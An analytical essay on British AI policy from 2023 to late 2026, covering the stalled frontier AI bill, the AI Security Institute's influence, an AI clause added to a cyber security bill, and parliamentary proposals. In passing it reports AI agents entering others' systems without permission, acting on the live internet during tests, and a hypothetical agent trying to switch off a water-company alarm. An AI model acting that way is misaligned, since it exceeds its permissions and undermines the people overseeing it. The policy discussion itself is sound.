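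A third group wants early rules designed to produce evidence. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report*, published nine months after the statement, and four other signatories helped with it. The report recommended transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm, most of which Casper and colleagues had also asked for. So the two sides were closer than their exchange suggests. The 2024 statement had called for strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and had also suggested a registry of capable models.

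California then passed a law on these lines, SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes it as a way out of the "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. A year on, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still think California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It is too early to tell how much policymakers have learned from the law.

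Companies no longer all ask for delay. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft is an interested party, and many of those models belong to other companies. The paper also advised governments to build on industry's existing testing practices. This would save time, but a state that took much of its method from developers would inherit the bias that worries Casper and colleagues.

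The first group is right to want strong evidence behind any rule that stops a company from releasing a model, though the evidence need not be conclusive if the possible harm is large and irreversible. The third group has the better case on reporting duties and a duty to submit, because a mistake does little harm and the rule provides the missing information. Reynolds based his refusal on a concern about access to foreign technology, not on a lack of evidence, so more research by AISI would not address it.

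### Which rules need expertise first

A state may need much less expertise to write a rule than to use it.

| Rule | Expertise needed to write it | Expertise needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Hardly any | Someone who can judge a technical complaint |
| Incident reporting | A little, to define a serious incident | Investigators who can spot patterns across reports |
| Publishing safety policies and test results | A little | Readers who can tell a sound policy from a vague one |
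| Duty to submit a model | A little | A full testing team |
| Duty to pass a test | A great deal | A full testing team, and people who can defend its results in court |

Only a duty to pass a test needs years of testing before Parliament can write it sensibly. The other duties need experts to be ready when the rules take effect. An Act can set that date a year or two after it passes, so officials can hire the experts in the meantime.

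Incident reporting is the clearest case for legislating early. An official does not need a benchmark to recognise that an AI agent has entered someone else's computer system without permission, and the incidents of summer 2026 became public largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI chose to report them. Whistleblower protection is almost as simple, but the version that Casper and colleagues describe protects people who report breaches of AI regulations, so it would do little in a country without them. Parliament would also have to protect people who report serious danger, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

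Ministers can also take a power first and settle its details later, as they did in October 2026 with the amendment on AI cyber incidents. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) complained that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. This approach has a drawback, since companies cannot prepare for duties nobody has yet defined. Parliament can limit this drawback by writing the purpose and the maximum penalty into the Act and leaving only the technical details to ministers.

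By May 2024 AISI had about thirty technical staff and was already testing unreleased models. That was enough to begin applying a legal duty to submit models for testing, at least to the handful of companies then at the frontier. A lack of expertise therefore cannot explain why Britain still had no such duty two years later.

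## Why the promised bill did not appear between 2023 and summer 2026

In November 2024 ministers expected a law within about a year. By the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models, but the bill had no date. If missing knowledge kept Britain from legislating, the bill should have come closer as AISI learned more, and ministers should have explained each delay by something they still had to learn, such as which tests to trust or where to set a threshold.

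### From the Conservative refusal to Labour's promise

On 13 December 2023, Michelle Donelan, Sunak's technology secretary, ruled out an AI bill for that session of Parliament in evidence published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). AISI was then about six weeks old. Two months later, ministers responded to the White Paper consultation and said they would not legislate until understanding of risk had matured. They suggested targeted binding requirements for a few developers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but A&O Shearman's *UK AI policy developments and where next* noted that they did not commit to introducing them. Of all the delays, this one best fits the theory of building expertise before legislating, because the government had only just begun to test models.

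Labour wanted to legislate sooner. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, promised a statutory code, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The code would require companies to share test data with the government, tell it if they planned a system above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight. AISI had been open for only three months, so Kyle evidently didn't think the state needed years of learning first, though promises are easier to make in opposition. Labour's manifesto that June promised binding rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful models.

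Starmer became prime minister on 5 July 2024, and the King's Speech followed twelve days later. He had planned to include an AI bill but pulled it at the last minute for undisclosed reasons, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. The speech contained only a line about seeking legislation, and Bird & Bird found nothing in it or in the briefing notes about what the law would require. GZERO Media concluded that bills on cyber security and digital information seemed to have taken priority. That explanation is a guess, but it is plausible for a government less than two weeks old.

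On 26 July Kyle said a consultation on the proposals would follow shortly. The government promised it "shortly" again in January 2025, and in April the science minister, Patrick Vallance, said it would come "later this year", as the law firm RPC reported in *AI regulation*. It had still not appeared more than a year after Kyle's statement, when the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney complained about the delay in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). In June 2026 a Labour peer, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, was still asking when it would start, according to Parallel Parliament.

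The missing consultation counts against the idea that ministers delayed the bill because they knew too little. Governments consult partly to find out what they don't know about a proposed law, so ministers who lacked knowledge had good reason to consult early. Doing so would not have committed them to a bill.

### A bill that asked for little

In the summer of 2024, Kyle told technology firms that the legislation would not become a "Christmas tree bill", on which everyone hangs a favourite cause, Computing reported. At a Financial Times conference that November, he promised to legislate within the next year. The bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and, according to Tech Monitor, turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Kyle said the voluntary agreement was already "working" and called it "a good code", as quoted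 in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*.

Vallance told the Lords the same month that the law would build on commitments companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In December Kyle assured MPs that developers would not face stricter testing conditions once the framework became law, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*.

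By late 2024, ministers wanted to write into law roughly what leading companies had already agreed to do. They needed no new findings about AI models to do this, since AISI had been testing under voluntary agreements for about a year. They still had to decide which companies the law would cover and how to word the duties. While officials were working on the bill, the Tony Blair Institute warned that this would be complex and that there was no consensus to draw on. Its warning is the best evidence that a lack of knowledge was a problem at that stage. But disagreement among experts is a bigger obstacle to a law that sets safety standards than to one that only requires companies to hand over a model.

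### The new administration in Washington

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February Vice President Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris, and the same month the government delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. Ministers feared a backlash from the new administration and worried that a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. They were particularly worried about investment by American firms, City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said her committee had asked Vallance whether the delay was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

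These articles seem to rest largely on a single Guardian report, so they may not independently confirm the story. The report relied on unnamed Labour sources, who gave conflicting accounts. One said there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation, while another said a bill had been ready before Christmas and ministers were reluctant to introduce it.

If the first source was right, officials still had not worked out what to write, which could count as a kind of missing knowledge. Kyle had already described the bill's aims in public, so the problem was more likely the drafting than the idea. AISI's scientists could not have solved it by testing more models, because a state can have many people who understand AI and still have too few who can turn a promise into clauses.

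### Copyright joins the bill

In June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. According to Tech Monitor, Kyle now planned a wider bill on safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech. The Lords were in a standoff with ministers over a separate data bill, because many peers opposed the government's plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. A government source said ministers could use the AI bill as a "vehicle to find a solution on copyright". Tech Monitor repeated the earlier explanation that ministers had abandoned the narrow bill to stay aligned with the United States and keep attracting AI companies.

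Combining testing and copyright produced the kind of "Christmas tree" bill, loaded with extra provisions, that Kyle had promised to avoid. Leading developers had agreed to testing, at least in principle, but the creative industries and AI companies were nowhere near agreement on copyright. Because both subjects were in one bill, the testing provisions had to wait for an agreement on copyright.

On 17 November 2025, a peer asked whether a bill would follow the copyright talks. The minister replied that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until the talks were over (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Sunak had also argued for waiting, but now the government was waiting to learn whether two industries could reach a deal, which it could not find out by testing models. The talks did not settle the matter. According to Westminster Brief, ministers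 backed away from their own copyright proposals in March 2026, and a minister later admitted to the Lords that neither industry supported them.

### How the bill disappeared

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a reshuffle in September 2025. Labour was facing mounting criticism over the unkept promise, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. On 3 December Onwurah asked Kendall for a yes or no on an AI bill. Kendall answered that she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", and Onwurah said that sounded like a no. The exchange is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025).

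Labour had promised specific rules for a handful of companies, not an all-encompassing AI bill. Ministers themselves widened the bill in June, and six months later Kendall cited its breadth as a reason not to have one.

Instead, ministers hoped to deal with AI harms through the Online Safety Act, and with child sexual abuse material through an amendment to a crime bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Neither measure would have given AISI the right to examine a frontier model. When an MP asked for the AI bill's timetable in January 2026, Narayan replied that the government did not speculate on legislation for future sessions.

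Kendall also told the committee that growth was her "overwhelming focus", though she didn't give that as the reason for having no bill. She said she always wanted the facts, but that "if you waited until you had perfect evidence you would probably never act". On children's use of phones and social media, she said a proper randomised trial would take years and that she wanted to move quickly if she had to. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records that by July 2026 she was listing a ban on social media services for under-16s among her proudest achievements, although Parliament had yet to legislate for it. So the department was willing to commit to a law on incomplete evidence when ministers wanted one. Public opinion doesn't obviously explain the different treatment of frontier AI, since 88% of people in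 a survey cited by Tech Monitor thought the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no plans for further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) called the absence conspicuous after so many promises. Ministers could, however, find parliamentary time for AI when the purpose was to loosen rules. One of the 37, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let businesses test AI products in "sandboxes", where regulators temporarily relax the rules. Ministers had already told the Lords in March that they intended to legislate for such a scheme, the AI Growth Lab, according to Hansard (2026).

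On 4 June, Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped its policy on the most powerful models, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said ministers had abandoned a manifesto commitment without explanation. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, gave her most direct explanation after Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed her. According to Parallel Parliament, she said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood their own sectors and the risks in them.

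All of that was equally true in 2024, when Labour made the promise, so it cannot explain why the party changed its mind. It also contradicts the argument that the state knew too little to legislate, since Lloyd was saying that the regulators already knew enough. Lord Watson's question had been precise, but Lord Harper had described the promise as one about cross-sector legislation, which may have led Lloyd to answer a slightly different question.

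On 16 July a minister came closer to the original theory. According to Westminster Brief, she told the Lords that the government was fortunate to have AISI's advice and would act if it found gaps in the law. She did not say what would count as a gap.

### The lapsed plan and the end of the department

Starmer's government did some work on compulsory pre-release testing, but this lapsed before his successor, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department, so the reorganisation cannot have stopped it. Starmer's political weakness may have contributed. By May he was facing what IAPP called his sternest political test, and two months later he was out of office. In the June debate, Baroness Alexander asked whether ministers would make pre-release testing mandatory, and Lloyd's main reply did not address the question.

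Burnham abolished the department in his first week, three years after Sunak had created it. Ministers argued that responsibility for technology should be spread across government because every industry and public service depended on it. Ball described the result as fragmented in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). AI policy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The business department took over AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the culture department took over online safety. Narayan gained the right to attend Cabinet, but Ball thought it unclear how much of this work the AI minister would oversee.

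Two trade bodies, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had told Burnham that this would be "the wrong change at the wrong time", according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that critics warned legislation could stall, while supporters hoped for better coordination in the end. One consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. The bill was already two years late, so the upheaval could explain a quiet summer but not the earlier delay.

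### The case for holding back

Ministers had better arguments for caution than those they usually gave in public. One was that a narrow bill might have dated quickly. Kendall complained to MPs in July 2026 that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. AI chatbots had barely existed when the debate over it began. She worried that technology would get round any specific rules Parliament wrote. This is a serious objection to a detailed statute, but it has less force against a duty to submit models, which would apply as easily to new kinds of model as to old ones. Kendall herself concluded that Parliament should find ways to legislate faster.

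A stronger argument for the delay is that a law might have put AISI's access to models at risk. A minister told the Lords that by June 2026 AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief. Lord Tarassenko said in the debate on 4 June that it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. If Britain had passed a law over American objections in 2025, the companies or the White House might have cut back the access that the law was meant to secure. Nobody can rule this out, but Kyle's bill would have required companies to give only what they had already agreed to give. Even without a British law, Washington cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and asked companies that September to hold new models back from AISI.

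The investment argument is harder to judge. Britain already has some of the world's highest power prices, according to Computing, so ministers had reason to fear adding another disadvantage. In the Lords debate of November 2025, a peer cited an analysis that blamed the EU's AI Act for a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies and for compliance costs of up to €500,000 a year on high-risk systems. But the EU law covers far more businesses than Labour's bill would have, and a testing duty on a few frontier developers would hardly have affected start-ups. The more realistic fear was that one of those developers would build its next office or data centre elsewhere, perhaps with encouragement from Washington.

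### Was knowledge the obstacle?

The table sorts the reasons by subject and separates what ministers said in public from what others reported.

| Kind of reason | Reason | Delay | Who gave it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding of risk had to mature | 2023–24 | Ministers | The 2024 consultation response |
| Knowledge | No firm proposals yet | Early 2025 | One unnamed Labour source | Computing |
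| US relations | Stay aligned with the Trump administration | Early 2025 and June 2025 | Press reports | Computing; Tech Monitor |
| Copyright | Solve copyright in the same bill | June 2025 | Unnamed government source | Tech Monitor |
| Copyright | Wait for the copyright talks to finish | November 2025 | A minister | Hansard |
| Growth policy | Avoid deterring AI investment | Early 2025 and June 2025 | Press reports | City AM; Tech Monitor |
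| Parliamentary time | Other bills took priority | July 2024 | A journalist's inference | GZERO Media |
| Departmental change | The break-up would slow policymaking | From July 2026 | Critics | Howse and Figueiredo |
| Choice of approach | Specific measures, not one big bill | December 2025 | Kendall | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
| Choice of approach | Existing regulators should handle most AI | June 2026 | Lloyd | Parallel Parliament |

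The order in which the explanations appeared is more informative than how many there were of each kind. The one clear statement that ministers knew too little about AI comes from the earliest period, when it was most likely to be true. After that, AISI's knowledge grew and the explanations shifted to Washington, copyright and the merits of existing regulators. Counting the rows would prove little, because ministers choose what to say in public and the reasons they least want to discuss tend to come from unnamed sources.

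A lack of knowledge held the bill back only if more knowledge would have let it go ahead. That may have been true until the middle of 2024, but it is very hard to believe of February 2025. Even if AISI had had twice the staff and twice the test results by then, ministers would still have faced the same American president and the same worries about investment. A friendlier administration in Washington might well have been enough to get the narrow bill into Parliament that year, before anyone added copyright to it. This judgement relies on unnamed sources, but it also fits ministers' public conduct, such as promising a consultation for two years without holding one.

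Neither Sunak's ministers nor Starmer's publicly proposed requiring AI models to pass tests before release, the one kind of rule that would have needed much more of the knowledge AISI was gaining.

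## The move towards legal powers in autumn 2026

In October 2026, three months after Burnham took office, ministers proposed a clause that could put legal duties on AI developers. Parliament had been asking for similar measures since early September. Peers wanted emergency powers, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI law that would create an oversight body with enforcement powers and set rules for the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

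The Joint Committee on Human Rights was worried mainly about discrimination, privacy and whether people harmed by AI could get a remedy. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report, looks for weaknesses both before companies deploy a system, including in regulators' testing, and afterwards, when it may be unclear who is liable. AISI does little work on most of these subjects, so the committee could have made much the same case if AISI had never existed.

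Ministers were slow to commit themselves. On 16 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote asking about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject, and that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October he sounded firmer, saying in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "We will legislate wherever necessary".

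Narayan has also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The two remarks are compatible, but he did not explain in either what would make a bill necessary. The government avoided the question by amending an existing bill.

### What the October clause would do

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates regulations from 2018. It tightens the rules for health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage IT for others. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines.

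On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI, including the risk that people lose control of an AI system. He wanted to know how organisations could identify and report near misses. For example, an engineer at a water company might stop an AI agent from switching off an alarm. Customers would be unaffected, so an ordinary duty to report disruption might not apply, but other water companies would want to know about the attempt.

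The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper, the official purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, which sounds like a power to investigate accidents. Smith, who opposes the clause, describes a much broader power to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions on any company that refuses.

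The clause would reach a developer through its customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service and so come within the bill. The same could happen if the customer uses a product that someone else built on an open-weight model, even though the model's developer might have no contract with the customer and might not know that it uses the model.

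The developer can be anywhere in the world. This is less unusual than Smith suggests, because the bill already applied to foreign companies in other industries. According to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill brings data centres and other newly covered businesses into the regime if they provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established.

The official description and Smith's could both be accurate. A clause can have a modest purpose and still give ministers wide powers to pursue it. How widely they use those powers depends on secondary legislation, which the government has promised to write after consulting the industry. That legislation could require a handful of developers to answer questions after a serious incident, or require regular tests of every model a hospital uses.

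The link to essential services also leaves large gaps. The clause would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September, since no British power station or hospital could use the model either. Nor would it cover a model that helps an amateur plan a virology experiment, unless an essential service relied on that model. The clause falls well short of Labour's manifesto promise to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, because it covers only those that supply essential services.

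Another change tabled with it would restrict the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British officials could still tell the American government what they learned about a developer, which could make it more comfortable with the clause.

Business Quarter reports that the bill was back in the Commons by late November, but it was not yet law. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" the bill and that ministers would table a further amendment. The AI duties would need secondary legislation even after Royal Assent.

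### Objections to the clause

Smith's best objection is that the clause would get little scrutiny. The government tabled it just before the bill's last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected a single day, Monday 26 October, to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs had finished their line-by-line work on the bill in February, eight months before the clause existed. By contrast, Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill as a whole had been in development for more than five years.

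On 12 October Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. He can't have done much of that in seven days. The promised consultation on secondary legislation would partly make up for this, but by then ministers would already have the power, and Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole. It would have been better to consult on the clause during the summer.

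Smith's other main objection is that Britain has no developer of general-purpose AI of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. If British rules are a nuisance, companies may release their models in Britain late or not at all, and British security teams would lose tools they need. Her example is a flaw that someone had found that week, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

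She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, which has a much broader AI law. If British rules became as demanding as the EU's, and regulation explained the whole difference, Britain might lose or wait for about four more releases in every hundred. That would be a real drawback, but not a very large one, and the October clause is far narrower than the EU's law. Britain also reached 7% without any law on frontier AI, so some of those delays must have other causes, such as data protection law or a company's commercial plans.

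A simple percentage hides differences in importance between models. Losing four minor chatbots would matter little, while a four-month delay to the best tool for finding software flaws could do serious damage. This would be a strong objection to a rule that kept such a tool out of Britain until a regulator approved it, but it is a weaker objection to a duty to explain an incident.

Other critics thought the bill did too little. On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee said it fell short of the security standards the country needed, Martin reports. The committee wanted ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and ensure that regulators had the resources to enforce it. Those resources matter for the AI clause because a regulator that mostly deals with water companies will not have people who can test a frontier model, whereas AISI does. If ministers use the clause ambitiously,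 it could be the first British law whose enforcement depends on AISI's expertise, though AISI's hundred or so specialists are already busy.

### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, before it questioned the companies and AISI. The committee said it would compare the new protections in the cyber bill with what it heard.

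MPs agreed their report on 10 November, four weeks after that first hearing, and published it on 18 November. They already had some evidence from an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Listing gaps in the law is easier than drafting clauses to fill them, but a committee of eleven MPs with a small staff took a month to list the gaps in British law on frontier AI, while the government had not managed to publish a consultation in more than two years.

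The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee presents regulation as a condition for economic growth. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise British labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. At the top of that range, the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The MPs argue that businesses and the public will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is a response to ministers who treat regulation mainly as a threat to investment. But the committee needs evidence that a law would increase trust enough to affect adoption, and people often use technology they say they distrust.

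The table takes the committee's ten gaps in order. The judgements in the second and third columns are not the committee's.

| Gap in British law | Could Parliament have written a rule in 2023? | What AISI's work adds |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Only in general terms | Measurements of what models can do, though not of how much risk is acceptable |
| No legal right of access to models | Yes | Knowledge of what testers need, such as a version with safeguards off |
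| No independent checks on safety claims | Yes, by requiring outside audits | Methods that an auditor could use |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | In outline | Experience of its own July incident, when agents under test acted on the live internet |
| No safety evidence required before release | Yes, by requiring companies to submit whatever evidence they have | A basis for judging whether the evidence is any good |
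| No compulsory incident reporting | Yes | People who can interpret the reports |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Yes, though officials would have struggled to know when to use it | Reasons to use the power in a particular case |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | In outline | An estimate that open-weight models match closed ones' cyber abilities after four to seven months |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Yes | Very little |
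| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Very little |

AISI's work is most useful when somebody has to judge a particular model. It is of little help with rules on liability or whistleblowers, which mostly raise legal questions.

In 2023, AISI's founding paper named the danger of systems that escape human control, but no serious example existed, so it was hard to say what a law on training and internal use should require. By autumn 2026 there were several serious examples, including agents that had accessed government systems. The MPs wanted enforceable containment, a legal duty on developers to keep such systems within the limits set for them.

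To close the gaps, the committee proposed legislation that would include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the general duty employers already have towards their workers. Parliament would not need to list every hazard in advance, so the duty would still apply to a danger that nobody thought of in 2026. It would also give wide discretion to whoever decides that a developer has done too little. The MPs wanted this duty alongside targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. They asked the government for a strategy explaining how these would fit together.

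They wanted a regulator separate from AISI to enforce the law. This would protect AISI's research time and its frank conversations with developers. But the regulator would need technical evidence, and at first nearly all of the government's experts would be at AISI. Companies would soon treat AISI as part of the regulator if it passed on everything it learned, but if it shared nothing, the regulator would have to hire its own testers, competing with AISI for the same few people. Parliament would need to specify which findings AISI must hand over, perhaps only those about serious dangers that a company had failed to fix.

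The committee's most forceful proposal is a power to halt a model. If AISI and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe, a public body would decide instead of the developer. A British order could stop a company from supplying a closed model to British customers, although the model would keep running elsewhere. If an open-weight model had already been released, an order would come too late. The MPs therefore wanted separate safeguards for irreversible releases, and were particularly concerned about Chinese developers, who are releasing more and more open-weight models.

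Ministers told the Lords in July that they would act if they found gaps in the law. Four months later, a committee gave them a list of ten gaps. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal answer is due in January 2027. OpenAI has also called for legislation, which makes it harder for ministers to say that the industry would not accept a law. A large developer that already submits models to AISI might lose little if submission became compulsory, and could gain if its rivals had to submit theirs too. Support from such a developer is therefore better evidence that a modest law is workable than that it would be strict enough.

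### AISI's letter and Burnham's four guardrails

The directors of the AI Security Institute briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a four-page letter on 29 November, which he asked them to publish the next day. They warned that current safety techniques may not work for much more capable systems. This complicates the committee's proposals, because the MPs want developers to produce evidence of safety before release. If the techniques don't work, developers could not produce that evidence for such systems with the methods they have. A strict law would then keep those systems off the market until researchers developed better methods. Some people would consider that the purpose of such a law, but ministers could not present it as a light administrative duty. A weaker law would accept the best evidence available, and a company might satisfy it with a system that nobody could show to be safe.

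Burnham gave his response on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He said AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He based this on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. Two days earlier he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were.

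The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
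4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails closely match several of the gaps the committee identified. A British Act could cover both, at least for companies that do business in Britain. Given AISI's warning, the first is as much a research goal as a rule. The fourth is too general to enforce. All four could have appeared in a speech in 2023, but AISI's expertise will matter if governments try to turn them into standards.

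Burnham said he would seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, but he did not promise a British law to put the guardrails into effect. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. The only domestic legislation in his office's statement is the cyber bill. A week later, his business secretary rejected mandatory testing.

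One advantage of the international route is that the United States and China are both in the G20. An agreement that Washington supported could also prevent another interruption like the one in September. But G20 agreements are political commitments that no court enforces. If the Manchester Compact calls for developers to be open with governments and independent testers, it will repeat much of what they agreed to at Bletchley in 2023. To go further, at least some members would have to pass their own laws, and Britain would be in a better position to ask for this if it had already passed one.

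Burnham's firmest domestic commitments involved money and organisation. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's new international work is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and to offer its expertise to other countries. These are sensible uses of a good institute, but they also mean that its advice now contributes more directly to an international agreement than to a British bill.

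### Why ministers moved

Under the British theory of change, AISI's evidence would lead to a law. Autumn 2026 is the best test of that theory so far, because ministers finally proposed legal powers over AI developers and gave some of their reasons.

AISI clearly had some influence. When Narayan announced that he was considering changes to the cyber bill, he gave "how fast AI capabilities are advancing" as the reason. AISI is the government's main adviser on that subject. It was also one of the four public bodies that issued the announcement, and it was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

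But similar evidence had already failed to produce a law. AISI published its striking cyber results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, yet the King's Speech a month later included no plans to regulate frontier AI. This suggests that AISI's findings were not enough on their own. The comparison is imperfect, because ministers settle most of a King's Speech well in advance, and Burnham, who became prime minister in July, may have taken the subject more seriously than Starmer did.

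The summer's incidents with AI agents are a more convincing cause. Narayan referred back to his September statement about them when he announced the possible changes to the bill. The changes also fit this explanation, because ministers asked for ways to report near misses, investigate incidents and learn from them, which governments usually want after something has gone wrong. If ministers had been responding mainly to AISI's test results, they would have had more reason to ask for testing before release.

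The effects of the incidents and of AISI's expertise are hard to separate completely. One of the incidents happened during AISI's own tests, and its staff could explain to ministers why an agent's odd behaviour was more than a software fault. Without them, officials might have dismissed the early cases or relied on the companies' explanations. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents themselves, so ministers would have heard about the problem even without the institute.

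In the last full week of November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted them, according to The Straits Times. Within about a week, the Prime Minister's Office said the government would amend the cyber bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. The amendment is small because it only promises a review, but it was an unusually direct response to the attack, and AISI's tests had little to do with it.

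Resignations from AI companies probably influenced Parliament more than the government. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that public attention to the subject surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The business committee cited whistleblower testimony, resignations and warnings from security officials when it opened its inquiry, and its first witnesses were former employees. Ministers had noticed too, since Narayan told companies to listen when their scientists warned of serious dangers. Yet the October clause does not protect those scientists, which would be an odd omission if their warnings had been the main reason for the clause.

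Public opinion does not explain the timing well, because large majorities had told pollsters in earlier years that the government should be able to stop dangerous AI products, and ministers had not acted. Voters who have long wanted a rule put little pressure on ministers until the subject is in the news, as it was in September. The coverage may have made a delay more embarrassing, but the ministers' statements do not show how much it influenced them.

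The temporary loss of access to new models had less effect on the government's proposals than one might expect. AISI's work depends on that access, but when AISI lacked it in September, ministers negotiated with the companies and Washington rather than asking Parliament for a legal right. On 12 October Narayan announced the return of access and possible changes to the cyber bill in one statement, but treated them as separate subjects. The clause he then tabled does not secure access before release. The episode had more influence on the business committee, which listed the lack of statutory access second among its ten gaps.

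The cyber bill also helps explain the move towards legal powers. It was already in the Lords, had a few weeks left for amendments, and dealt with a related subject. Ministers could add a clause on AI without finding parliamentary time for a new bill or reopening the argument over copyright that had helped to stop the last one. Because an amendment has to stay within the scope of its bill, the clause regulates frontier developers only through their sales to power stations and hospitals, a limit nobody would have chosen on the basis of AISI's findings.

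On this evidence, the incidents were probably the main reason ministers acted in October, and the cyber bill determined what they could do quickly. AISI's advice helped them understand the incidents and may have made them act sooner. Its clearest effect came in November, when AISI's directors briefed Burnham and he publicly adopted much of their concern the next day. That is impressive influence for a body with no legal powers, but it produced a diplomatic plan rather than a bill.

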